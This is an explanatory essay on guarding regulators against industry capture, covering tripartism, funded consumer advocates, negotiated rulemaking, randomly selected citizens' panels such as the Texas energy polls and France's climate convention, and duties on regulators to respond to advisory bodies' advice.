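A consumer council can advise a regulator, but the regulator may still settle matters with a company later, without the council present. Under tripartism, a public-interest group joins the negotiations between the regulator and the company, sees the same documents they do and can go to court if it thinks the company is breaking the rules. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) because cooperating with companies often gets regulators better results but also makes capture easier.

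Their proposal is about enforcing existing rules. They thought it might also help in writing new ones, though participation would then be too narrow if only one group held the third seat.

### The game between regulator and company

Ayres and Braithwaite start with an example from the political scientist John Scholz. A company emits sulphur and can either comply in good faith or evade the rules. The regulator can be flexible and overlook technical violations, or it can enforce every rule to the letter. The table shows how much pollution the company removes each year and how much the removal costs.

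| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies in good faith** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Company evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the company and the regulator play only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, the company saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator gets 25 more tons removed by being strict. So they end up removing 75 tons for $3 million, although good faith from the company and flexibility from the regulator would have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

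When a company and a regulator deal with each other repeatedly, each can start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move, a strategy known as tit for tat. A company that evades this year will face a strict regulator next year. With the payoffs above, cooperation can last if both sides give next year's result more than half the weight of this year's.

Cooperation depends on inspectors and companies expecting to meet again. It is easier when the same inspector visits the same few companies for years, and when inspectors used to work in the industry. But long acquaintance also lets a company learn which officials will go easy on it. A study of 96 Australian agencies, co-written by Braithwaite, found that agencies with repeated contact and inspectors from industry prosecuted less, which could reflect either cooperation or capture. Rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion reduce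 the risk of capture but also make cooperation harder.

In the model, capture means that the official starts to count the company's costs as well as the public's benefits. Suppose that removing 25 tons is worth $1 million to the public. An official who counts only the public's benefits will punish an evader, because removing 75 tons is better than removing 50. Once the company's costs get more than a third of the weight, the official will prefer to leave the evader alone.

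Some sympathy for the company is useful because it can stop an official from demanding an expensive scrubber after the company has cut its emissions more cheaply. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", though it would not count as capture on Carpenter and Moss's definition because the public gains from it. But with these payoffs, the useful and harmful kinds of sympathy both begin at a weight of one third, so a company that had won over the official could also evade the rules without being punished.

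### What a third player changes

Tripartism gives a public-interest group three rights: access to all the information the regulator has, a seat when the regulator and the company negotiate, and the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In workplace safety, the simplest example, an elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the meeting at the end of the inspection and receives the report. If the inspector fails to act on a dangerous machine, the representative can take the case further. Most Australian states had adopted something close to this by the time the book appeared.

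A company that has won over the regulator must also win over the group. In the table, evading a flexible regulator saves the company $1 million a year. If winning over the regulator costs $300,000 a year, evasion is profitable. If three groups can also enforce the rules, and each costs as much to win over, the total rises to $1.2 million a year and evasion loses money. Some activists will refuse any amount, and then the money spent on everyone else is wasted.

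The public's advocacy group can also make an honest inspector's job easier. The inspector can impose a penalty without spoiling a good working relationship by telling the company that the group will go to court if the regulator does nothing.

### Can companies capture the third player too?

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that public-interest groups can also be captured by the companies. Adding a second group to watch the first would not solve this, because someone would then have to watch the second. They propose making the seat contestable, meaning that someone else could take it. The idea comes from economics, where a company with few rivals may keep its prices low for fear that a new competitor will enter the market. Similarly, the leaders of a public-interest group will be more careful if their members can see what they agreed to and vote them out, or if another group can replace theirs.

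Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991), an earlier version of the argument, describes how the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations could afford to send people to only about 50 standards committees at a time in the early 1980s. The federation sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew that it might still turn up. The article also mentions a proposal to choose which groups get a seat by giving every citizen a voucher to pass on to a group. The government would fund and recognise the groups that collected the most vouchers.

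Contestability is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Tripartism* notes that few real markets are contestable, and that several studies had rejected the theory for American airlines, once a favourite example. Rival groups are also likely to be scarcest where the public is least organised, which is where the regulator most needs a third player. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence.

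Companies tend to worry about the opposite, that the group will be a zealot. But the regulator and the company will both resist an extreme demand. Suppose the law requires a company to remove 100 tons and the company offers 60. If the regulator splits the difference, they settle on 80. If a group with equal bargaining power joins and asks for 140, the average of the three positions is 100. The group would have to ask for more than 200 before the result was further from the legal requirement than the 80 tons agreed without it. Ayres and Braithwaite also think that groups become more moderate once they have real power, because they no longer need to impress their members with symbolic victories.

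The evidence they cite is thin and mixed. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective in American states where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints, and workers may complain more because enforcement is poor. Another study found that safety committees of managers and workers on American job sites solved most problems quickly, including hazards that no regulation covered. In serious disputes, however, managers sometimes just announced a decision and the workers gave way. Weak advocates therefore seem a bigger danger than overzealous ones, and legal rights will not strengthen them unless someone also pays for lawyers and technical advisers.

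### Four ways to pay for an advocate

In *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs*, Schwarcz (2014) draws on insurance regulation to compare two approaches. In proxy advocacy, the government sets up an independent office to argue for the public. Tripartite programmes instead strengthen outside groups, for example by giving them advisory seats or reimbursing their costs. The table applies his distinction to three American arrangements and one European one.

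| Arrangement | Type | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State advocate's office | Proxy | The state, or a levy on companies | Politicians can cut its budget |
| Compensation for groups that intervene in California | Tripartite | The company, and through it the customers | The regulator decides the claim |
| Consumer representatives at US insurance regulators' meetings | Tripartite | The regulators' association | It pays for travel, not research |
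| Finance Watch | Tripartite | EU grants, foundations and members | Funders may not renew |

State advocates are most common in utility regulation. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) count 31 American states that created a utility consumer advocate in the 25 years from 1970. Electricity customers had a lot at stake in rate decisions but could not realistically take part in such complex legal proceedings, as the National Council on Electricity Policy explains in *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*. Texas has a similar office for insurance, the Office of Public Insurance Counsel (OPIC). OPIC says it reviews insurers' rates and policy forms, files objections and can join rate hearings as a party.

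The California Public Utilities Commission compensates outside groups for taking part in its cases. Early in a case, a group gives notice that it intends to claim and shows that taking part without compensation would cause it significant financial hardship. After the decision, it submits its time records and must show that it made a substantial contribution. It can qualify even if the commission accepted only part of its argument. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers. The group has to cover its own costs until the award arrives, which is hard for a small organisation.

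Finance Watch began work in 2011 to counter bank lobbying in Europe, and it takes no money from the financial industry. A 2017 EU law set aside up to €6 million over four years for Finance Watch and a second group, Better Finance, or €750,000 a year each if they shared it equally. That pays for a small team of specialists, who still have to ignore most consultations. One such organisation could not balance the industry responses to the European Banking Authority's open calls, but it may do more good on the few rules it follows closely.

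### Consumer advocates in insurance

PropertyCasualty360 (2009) reports that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, paid for Schwarcz himself to attend its meetings as a consumer representative. He used the role to ask regulators to publish how well each insurer pays its claims and how often customers sue it.

The NAIC's programme is cheap and open to many groups, though it excludes organisations that receive significant funding from insurers. NAIC (2019) lists 20 funded representatives and 14 unfunded ones. The association pays for flights, hotels and meals, which helps advocates attend meetings, but much of their work takes place between meetings. One of the best-known funded representatives said in InsuranceNewsNet's *Longtime consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum to retire from NAIC duties* that regulators "sort of listen" to him but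 that the industry "just has a lot more influence".

California goes much further. Under Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, consumer groups can challenge an insurer's proposed rate increase, and the insurer must reimburse their costs. Bailey (2024), in *Calif. watchdog group taking in millions, but may be saving consumers billions*, reports that one group, Consumer Watchdog, had received more than $21 million since the law passed. That is about $600,000 a year. The group says its work has saved Californians billions, a figure its critics dispute.

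The programme has had trouble keeping the advocate's seat open to competing groups. Any qualified group may intervene, and Schwarcz wrote in 2012 that diverse organisations had done so until about 2004. But the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) says that Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote Proposition 103, has dominated the programme since it began. ICLE also complains that groups can challenge a rate with generic criticisms copied from earlier cases. The office of Ricardo Lara, the state's insurance commissioner, has accused Consumer Watchdog of "defending its own piggy bank", according to the Los Angeles Times' *He claims to have saved California homeowners billions* (2024).

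In 2025 Lara proposed new rules for paying these groups. Consumer Watchdog (2025) objected that the rules would let him reduce or deny payment whenever he did not expressly adopt a group's position. Lara's department released an amended text in February 2026 (Fuchs, 2026, *The Department of Insurance Continues Rulemaking to Address Intervenor Compensation*). Lara later refused to withdraw the rules. In *Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara Response to letter opposing transparency and accountability reforms*, he argues that the system has lacked basic accountability for policyholders' money.

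Customers ultimately pay for the advocate and deserve to know what they are getting, so a group should have to show what it added to the case. But a regulator who can withhold an advocate's pay for disagreeing with him has considerable power over a critic. An independent judge could instead set awards based on whether the group supplied evidence or analysis that the decision had to address, and could refuse to pay for copied arguments. The state could also offer start-up grants to new groups, because a programme that pays only at the end of a case favours groups that already have money.

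### Do advocates change rates?

The best numbers come from electricity regulation. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, studied rate reviews of American electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. In these reviews, a state commission decides how much profit a utility may earn on its shareholders' investment. Commissions in states with a consumer advocate allowed returns that were 0.45 percentage points lower on average, all else equal. That cut the average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%. Utilities also went through fewer rate reviews in those states, which suggests that they put off asking for increases.

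Advocates were also associated with lower residential rates relative to those of other customers. RMI, an energy research organisation, cites a 2013 study that estimates the average household's saving at $42 a year, or 3.6% of its bill. Part of that saving may have come from higher bills for shops and factories. Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario’s Energy Sector* (2016) suggests the reverse problem in Ontario, where large industrial and commercial users dominated consumer representation. A legislature that creates a consumer advocate should therefore specify which consumers the advocate represents.

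These findings are fairly convincing evidence of influence, since the researchers controlled for differences between states. However, the findings cannot rule out that states created advocates when their politics were already turning against the utilities. An earlier study, *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions*, also associated elected utility commissioners with lower returns, so a public advocate is not the only way to get them. A lower return is not always good for the public, because a utility may put off repairs if its return is too low.

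It is less clear that an advocate would have the same effect on a new rule. A rate case produces a number, recurs every few years, and lets each party demand evidence and question witnesses. Rulemaking offers fewer of these advantages. Even in electricity, according to Katz and Schneider (2023), advocates must now attend working groups, task forces and legislative hearings as well as rate cases. An advocate in a new field would need enough staff to do the same and a legal right to see the companies' data.

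### Negotiated rulemaking

Negotiated rulemaking brings outside groups in earlier, to help write the rule. *Reg Neg Redux* (2014) traces its modern form to a 1979 essay by the law professor Peter Schuck on the shortcomings of adversarial rulemaking. The US Congress endorsed the procedure in 1990. The procedure has four main steps.

1. A convener talks to the people the rule would affect, advises the agency whether negotiation could work and suggests who should take part.
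2. The agency announces the committee and invites anyone it has overlooked to apply. The committee normally has no more than 25 members, including someone from the agency.
3. A facilitator chairs the meetings, and the members try to agree on a text. Agreement means unanimity unless they choose another definition.
4. The agency publishes a proposed rule and takes public comments in the usual way.

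The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* points out that the committee's agreement does not bind the agency or anyone else. The public can therefore still object, but the agency may change a compromise that the groups spent months negotiating.

Supporters expected negotiation to save time and prevent lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) found that six of the 12 negotiated rules adopted by EPA had ended up in court, a higher rate than for EPA's rules overall. He found no clear advantage in speed either. Government Executive's *Study* (1998) quotes his conclusion that the procedure "so far has not proven itself superior" to ordinary rulemaking. He argued that negotiation can create conflict. One likely reason is that it gives people new things to fight about, such as who gets a seat and whether the final rule honours the deal.

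Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule was equally likely to be challenged in court, that likelihood could plausibly have been anywhere between about 20% and 80%. Agencies may also have picked unusual rules to negotiate. But the result is strong evidence against the claim that negotiation eliminates litigation.

Philip Harter, a lawyer and prominent supporter of negotiated rulemaking, disputed the study. Coglianese (2001) replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* that the evidence did not support Harter's criticisms and that negotiation had still not delivered its promised benefits. The Congressional Research Service notes that studies have reached different conclusions. Speed and lawsuits are also narrow measures of success. A negotiated rule might be worth some delay if it worked better in practice, and a rule that nobody challenged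 might have given the strongest party what it wanted.

### When negotiation favours the party with the most staff

Joint drafting takes far more work than answering a call for comments. If a committee holds ten two-day meetings and each day of talks needs two days of preparation, a member will spend 60 days on it, more than a quarter of a working year. A trade association can send one person and have engineers and lawyers check the text overnight. For a charity with four employees, those 60 days are about 7% of annual staff time.

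The imbalance grows when the committee splits into subgroups that meet at the same time, or when members volunteer to write the drafts. Consumer members of the EU's financial advisory councils faced the same difficulty. The imbalance also grows when only the companies have the data, because nobody else can tell whether a proposed limit is achievable.

Requiring unanimity can protect a small group from being outvoted, but it also gives every company a veto. If no rule exists yet, a company that wants none can get its way by prolonging the talks until everyone else gives up. The regulator can prevent this by setting a deadline and announcing the rule it will propose if the talks fail. That rule should be strict enough that companies would rather reach an agreement.

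Negotiation suits a rule with a handful of disputed points and affected groups that are easy to identify and already organised. Even then, the regulator's staff should write the working drafts, and the regulator should publish each one for outside comment. It should also avoid holding meetings in parallel and give public-interest members the same pay and technical help that a consumer council needs. American law lets an agency pay the reasonable expenses of members who could not otherwise afford to take part. A regulator that cannot provide this support would do better to draft the rule itself and consult each group separately.

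## Panels of randomly selected citizens

Negotiated rulemaking favours organisations that can spare staff for months of meetings. A citizens' panel brings in randomly selected people who do not represent any organisation. A small panel, often of 12 to 15 people, is usually called a citizens' jury, and a larger one is called a citizens' assembly. A Deliberative Poll gathers a couple of hundred people and gives them the same questionnaire before and after they discuss the subject.

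### How a panel works

Most panels share the first two steps below. The details of the other steps come from Deliberative Polls that eight Texas electricity companies held between 1996 and 1998, which *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) describes.

1. Invitation. The organisers write to thousands of people chosen at random. In Germany and Italy, where municipalities keep the population registers, they must first draw a sample of municipalities, as *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) explains.
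2. Selection. A second lottery picks the panel from the volunteers, within quotas that make it resemble the population. In an example from *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), a panel of 100 must have 30 to 36 members with a college degree. Organisers also choose alternates in case members drop out.
3. Payment. The Texas companies paid people $50 for agreeing to come and another $100 to $150 for attending. They also provided meals and hotel rooms.
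4. Briefing. A committee of interested groups assembled papers with the main arguments for and against each option. It included consumers, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users, and all of them agreed that the papers were fair.
5. Discussion. Members talked in groups of 12 to 20, each with a trained moderator, and worked out what they wanted to ask.
6. Witnesses. They put their questions to experts who disagreed with one another, then returned to their groups.
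7. Result. Members filled in the questionnaire again, each on their own. A citizens' assembly would agree on written recommendations instead.

### What quotas can and cannot correct

Most people decline the invitation, and some groups decline more often than others. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes the resulting pool of volunteers as typically very skewed. The table shows how this might happen if graduates make up 30% of the population and volunteer three times as often as everyone else.

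| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Volunteers | 180 (6%) | 140 (2%) |
| Places on a panel of 100, simple lottery | 56 | 44 |
| Places on a panel of 100, with quotas | 30 | 70 |

With quotas, one in six graduate volunteers gets a place, compared with half of the other volunteers. This exactly offsets the difference in how often the two groups volunteer, so people who receive a letter have, on average, a 1% chance of joining the panel, whether or not they are graduates.

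But the quotas correct only the imbalance in education. Suppose that half the people in each group are enthusiastic about technology, and that they too volunteer three times as often as the rest. Enthusiasts will make up 75% of the volunteers in both groups. The panel will have the right number of graduates, but about 75 of its 100 members will be enthusiasts, compared with half of the population.

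The organisers can add a quota for attitudes if they know how common each attitude is. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, propose a more general remedy, which uses survey data to estimate how likely each volunteer was to take part and then adjusts the lottery to compensate. This still depends on knowing which traits matter. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) points out that organisers must choose the traits before the selection, and tests which traits make people feel that a panel member represents them.

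The organisers of the Texas polls could check for hidden skew because they interviewed people by telephone before inviting them, which let them compare those who came with those who stayed at home. On average they interviewed 43% of the people they tried to reach, and 18% of those came, an overall response of less than 8%. The two groups gave significantly different answers to only 6% of the policy questions, roughly what chance alone would produce, though those who came knew more about electricity and were less satisfied with their supplier. The comparison leaves out the 57% who never gave an interview, but most organisers have less evidence than this. Anyone setting up a panel should ask a few questions about attitudes before mentioning the invitation.

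### Why lotteries resist capture, and where influence gets back in

A company can't spend years cultivating the members of a panel drawn by lot, as it can with experts who may join an advisory committee, because nobody knows in advance who the members will be. The members also have no reappointment to hope for. This protection is weaker on a panel that lasts for months, because lobbyists have time to find the members.

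Choosing members by lottery does not stop a company or the commissioning body from influencing the question they are asked. When France held a citizens' convention on climate in 2019 and 2020, the prime minister set its target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) watched the proceedings and found, in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, that the steering bodies strongly affected how members saw the issues. Members still had some freedom, and they took a carbon tax off the agenda.

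The people who write a panel's briefing and choose its witnesses have as much influence as those who write its question. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost, runs panels on ethical questions. NICE lists two of its own staff among the specialists who briefed one of these panels. The staff no doubt knew the subject well, but a panel also needs to hear from someone who thinks the agency is wrong. Companies should likewise give their evidence with their critics present.

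The Texas companies paid for their own polls and sat on the committees that oversaw them, but their opponents also sat on those committees, as a safeguard against rigged results. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that the committees approved the questionnaire, the briefing papers and the expert panels. Members had to agree only that every viewpoint was represented, which is much easier than agreeing on the right policy. Other regulators could copy this arrangement.

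Companies can also wait until the panel has disbanded and can no longer object, then lobby the officials who will decide what to do with its advice.

### How Texas electricity customers changed their minds

Texas required electricity companies to consult the public before building or buying new sources of power. The state's regulator wanted the companies to use scientific samples of people who had been given a chance to learn about the subject, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998). The first three of these polls asked similar questions, and the table gives members' average support for four aims before and after the discussions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

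| Aim | Central Power and Light | West Texas Utilities | Southwestern Electric Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using electricity more efficiently | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.81 |
| Building fossil-fuel plants | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| Using renewable energy | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.66 |
| Keeping costs low | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.56 |

Support for renewable energy fell slightly, apparently because members learned how much it cost and how reliable it was in the 1990s. But across all eight polls, the share who would pay something extra each month for aims such as more wind and solar power rose from 52% to 84%. In Houston, the share who ranked the lowest cost as their first priority fell from 42% to 33%, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Houston Light & Power Customers Voice Strong Opinions*.

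The polls had no control group, so a few eloquent speakers might have caused these shifts. This seems unlikely, because 231 experts appeared at the eight polls, most of them only once, and the results were similar each time. The opinions also lasted. More than a year after its poll, Central Power and Light asked the members about adding 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills to pay for a wind farm, and they approved.

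Lehr and colleagues report that the poll results surprised both the companies and the regulator. The companies began to include renewable energy in their plans, and a 1999 state law required electricity retailers to get about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. By 2003 Texas had more than 1,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity. Lehr and colleagues do not credit the polls alone, since Texas has plenty of wind and new wind farms could already compete with fossil-fuel plants on cost.

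Both accounts of the polls come from people involved in them. Fishkin developed the method, his research centre received fees from its trademark, and two of Lehr's co-authors helped stage the events. The companies also had little reason to resist, because all customers shared the extra cost of renewable energy. They might have fought harder if the members had asked for something that reduced their profits.

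### What happened to the French proposals

France's convention was much more ambitious. It had 150 members, lasted nine months, cost €6.7 million and produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit these "unfiltered" to parliament, a referendum or the officials who write regulations, although he kept the right to reject three. The German broadcaster DW reported that the resulting climate bill contained fewer than half of the proposals and that members felt let down.

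Sources differ on how many proposals the government eventually adopted. Carbone 4, a consultancy, compared the proposals with the measures that had emerged about two and a half years after the process began. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) looked at the longer term in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*.

| | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in part or modified | Not adopted |
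|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone 4 | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Neither count supports the common view that the government ignored the convention. But most of the proposals fall in the middle column, which can cover anything from a minor redraft to the removal of most of a measure's content. Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation. Companies usually do too. This does not show that companies caused the choice, but it is the pattern to look for when checking whether industry regained influence after a panel ended.

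Graham Smith, who co-wrote the study, coordinates a network on climate assemblies, so he may be inclined to judge the convention's influence generously. But he told Missions Publiques, in *Citizens' assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope*, that many assemblies had not had the effect he hoped for, partly because nobody had arranged any follow-up. Giraudet and colleagues, drawing on research into nearly 200 panels, say that politicians have mostly picked the recommendations they liked.

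Giraudet and colleagues also found little public support for the French members' work, and the members turned down the chance to put their proposals to a referendum. Ireland has done better by following its assemblies with referendums. Voters agreed with the assembly in two of the three referendums that Giraudet and colleagues mention. A regulator cannot hold a referendum on a technical rule, but it can publish the panel's reasons with its recommendations so that people outside the panel can judge them.

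### NICE's Citizens Council and the charge of a fig leaf

Some critics say panels exist to make decisions look legitimate after officials have already made them. When NICE set up its Citizens Council in 2002, an opposition politician called it a fig leaf. The council advised on the values behind NICE's decisions, such as whether a patient's age should count, but NICE kept it out of decisions on individual drugs. Atkinson and Sheard (2025) tell the council's history in *NICE*, drawing on documents and interviews.

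NICE considered drawing names from the electoral register but advertised in newspapers instead, so the council's members were not chosen by a true lottery. About 35,000 people expressed interest, 4,437 applied, and NICE filled the 30 places to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity and other traits. People who answer an advertisement are probably even less typical than people who accept an invitation. NICE hired an outside firm to run the meetings, partly because it worried about capturing its own panel and having members just repeat what it wanted to hear.

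The council's first question was "What should NICE take into account when making decisions about clinical need?" On the second day, the members made the facilitators leave so that they could work out for themselves what they were supposed to be doing. Open University researchers who observed the early meetings found that the four members from ethnic minorities, who had gained their places through quotas, spoke significantly less than average. *Citizens at the Centre*, an evaluation of the first four meetings, concludes that NICE found the council's reports useful but that they would disappoint anyone looking for a reasoned account of ordinary citizens' values.

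NICE's leaders said the council had directly influenced their thinking on age. The health economist Alan Williams argued to the council for favouring younger patients, but by his own account convinced only about a third of its members. NICE's published principles came to value lives equally at all ages. Yet Tony Culyer, who sat on NICE's board, recalled, "I don't think we ever changed very much". He thought the council was expensive and succeeded mainly by reassuring the board that its views were right. The council cost nearly £470,000 between 2002 and 2004, and stopped meeting in 2014.

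The critics are therefore partly right about NICE, though a board that finds the public agrees with its principles has still learned something. Texas is a better answer to them, because the companies and the regulator heard things they had not expected and changed their plans. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) reports that national climate assemblies seem to have had limited influence on policy, and that policy actors often decide what an assembly will discuss and how. A regulator can weaken the criticism by convening the panel before it drafts the rule and stating at the outset which parts the panel could change. It should also have to respond publicly to each recommendation.

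### Panels on AI

In 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex, and 40 people took part, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. Before the assembly met, the centre also surveyed 734 residents about their views on AI.

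The members made 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and human control over AI. The centre offers them as a "compass for policymakers", but policymakers have no obligation to follow them. The proposals are also much less specific than a rule. Almost everyone wants transparency, but a regulator has to decide what a company must disclose, to whom, and what to do when disclosure would help an attacker. A panel can help with those choices if someone asks it to.

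A small panel can't measure public opinion precisely, so its members' reasons are more useful than their vote totals. If 24 of 40 members support a proposal, the share of the whole population who would support it after the same discussions could plausibly be between 45% and 75%, even if the sample were perfectly random.

Others have called for larger or more permanent panels. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*). In 2026 a meeting of stakeholders in Edinburgh led to a similar call for a standing assembly in the UK (University of Edinburgh, *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). A standing assembly could check what the government did with its earlier advice, which a disbanded panel cannot do. But companies could get to know members who stayed for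 years, so drawing new members every few months would reduce that risk while keeping most of the benefit.

A company that develops AI could also commission a panel, as the Texas electricity companies did. It would need to give its critics the same control over the briefing and the witnesses. Ensuring that the company took the results seriously would be harder. Luskin and colleagues think the Texas companies did so partly because they knew the regulator was watching. Without a regulator, an AI company could choose a comfortable question, such as how polite its chatbot should be, and then ignore any answer it disliked. The panel might still improve the product, but its results would be poor evidence of what the public wants from a rule.

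### Which questions to ask

The other main criticism is that ordinary people cannot judge technical rules. The Texas polls provide some evidence for and against this. On average, members answered 39% of the factual questions correctly before the event and 61% afterwards. At Central Power and Light's poll, the share who knew which agency regulated electricity prices rose from 25% to 75%. Members learned a lot in a weekend, but the questions were basic and they still got about four in ten wrong. On three of the 28 questions, they did significantly worse after the discussions.

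The Texas panels considered which sources of power to prefer and how much extra to pay. They did not have to decide whether the power grid would stay stable, which is a question panels like these should not decide. Lehr and colleagues noticed that members' choices between energy sources changed a good deal during the polls, while their values changed little. Members seem to have used the new facts to work out what their existing values implied. That is a reasonable job for non-experts, provided someone supplies the facts.

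Most rules mix questions of value with technical ones, and the organisers have to separate them.

| Subject | Question for a citizens' panel | Question for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Should an extra year of life count the same at every age? | How much longer do patients live on this drug? |
| Electricity | How much more should customers pay for cleaner power? | How much wind power can the grid handle? |
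| AI | How much risk is acceptable in return for getting a useful model sooner? | Does this test detect a dangerous ability? |

The separation can go too far. The philosopher Norman Daniels objected that NICE's council was not truly deliberating unless it considered individual decisions. The council's trouble with its first question suggests that he was partly right. People find it harder to say what matters in general than to choose between two treatments, or two versions of a rule, when someone has explained what each would do and whom it would affect.

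For a rule on AI, experts could prepare three versions that differ in how long a company must test a model before release. They would estimate each version's cost and the harm it might prevent, and say how sure they were. Companies and their critics would check the estimates, and the panel would choose a version or ask for a fourth. Lawyers could then turn the choice into a detailed text, as legal and technical advisers did for the French convention. This would probably improve the recommendations' chances of being adopted, since Averchenkova and colleagues found that the French government responded better to detailed proposals. The members should vote on the final wording before they go home, in case the lawyers have changed the meaning.

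## Making the regulator answer the advice

A well-balanced advisory body can still have no influence. The regulator may keep the important questions off its agenda, send members the papers too late, or ignore their advice. Rules about chairs, minutes and deadlines make this harder, and so does a duty to respond, which requires the regulator to say publicly what it did with each piece of advice and why.

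### Running the meetings

Whoever chairs the meetings largely controls the agenda. *EU agencies' stakeholder bodies* (Busuioc and Jevnaker, 2022) reports that the executive director chairs the stakeholder body at the EU agencies for cybersecurity, fisheries control and food safety. Members benefit from the director's attention, but the director also decides when to move on to the next item. It would be better for members to elect their own chair and invite the director to attend. Any three members should be able to add an item to the agenda.

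The secretariat writes the minutes and often the first draft of the advice. A secretary who works for the regulator can protect it without falsifying anything, for example by recording a furious argument as "members raised some concerns". If the regulator supplies the staff, those staff should take instructions on content from the chair, and members should approve the minutes.

The body also needs the right to give advice that nobody requested. Without that right, members cannot point out that the regulator is asking the wrong questions. The stakeholder groups at the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities can ask their authority to investigate an alleged breach of EU law, and that authority's board must meet them at least twice a year. The forum that advises Frontex, the EU's border agency, can visit border operations.

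Voting rules determine which views go out under the body's name. In a hypothetical council of 12 company members, eight consumer members and ten academics, the companies would need four academics to carry a recommendation by simple majority, and the consumers would need eight. A two-thirds threshold would make it harder for the companies to speak for the whole council, because they would need eight academics. But it would also prevent the consumers from carrying a recommendation without at least two company votes, even if every academic supported them.

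Minority opinions largely solve this problem. The council can adopt its advice by simple majority, publish how each type of member voted, and attach any opinion that three or more members sign. An advisory body does not have to reach a decision, so it loses little by showing where its members disagree. Limiting these opinions to one page each would discourage companies from using them to prepare a lawsuit.

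Members also need time to read the papers. Before proposing in February 2025 to relax rules on companies' environmental and social duties, the European Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours to comment, from Friday evening to Saturday evening. All of them replied, but the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) found that the deadline excessively limited their chance to comment meaningfully. The Commission normally allows ten working days, which seems a sensible minimum for advisers who have other jobs. If papers arrive later than that, the item should wait for the next meeting unless the members agree to discuss it anyway.

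### Who writes the rules

A regulator that designs its own advisory body can choose rules that suit it. Busuioc and Jevnaker examined the founding laws and internal rules of all 34 decentralised EU agencies to find out how often this happens. They counted a body only if stakeholders, such as companies and campaign groups, made up more than half of its members.

| | Agencies |
|---|---|
| No stakeholder body | 18 |
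| Body required by law, with its membership fully specified | 5 |
| Body required by law, with its membership partly specified or not at all | 6 |
| Body set up voluntarily by the agency | 5 |

At 11 of the 16 agencies with a stakeholder body, the agency decided at least part of the membership. The results vary widely. The laws for Frontex and the EU's asylum agency each named only a few members and left the rest open. Frontex chose a forum of 14 members, while the asylum agency admitted more than 230 organisations. The aviation safety agency's founding law calls for a body that represents everyone affected by the agency's work. Its management board created one made up mainly of industry and allowed it to advise on all aspects of rulemaking.

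Legislators were much more careful with the three financial authorities, whose founding laws specify how many seats each type of member gets. Busuioc and Jevnaker think this is because these authorities draft detailed rules in an area where the European Parliament guards its own powers.

When agencies are left to choose, they see a risk that a narrow body will make capture more likely, and that a very broad one can give the agency so many allies that legislators hesitate to overrule it. Their study covers how the bodies were designed and doesn't test whether either risk has occurred. They also treat an agency's freedom to choose as evidence that the result reflects its preferences, though legislators may have left the details open because the agency knew the field better. Their count also depends on how they define a voluntary body, since they list the EMA among the agencies without one despite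 its long-standing working party of patients and consumers.

The founding law should settle the rules an agency would be most tempted to weaken: the balance of members, the choice of chair, the right to give unrequested advice and the agency's duty to respond. The agency can work out the rest and publish its reasons.

### What the regulator must say in reply

American law imposes the strongest duty to respond of the versions compared here. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to publish a concise statement of each final rule's basis and purpose. Courts have read this to require an answer to every significant comment, roughly meaning one that would call for a change in the rule if it were correct. A court can set aside a rule if the agency's reasons are inadequate.

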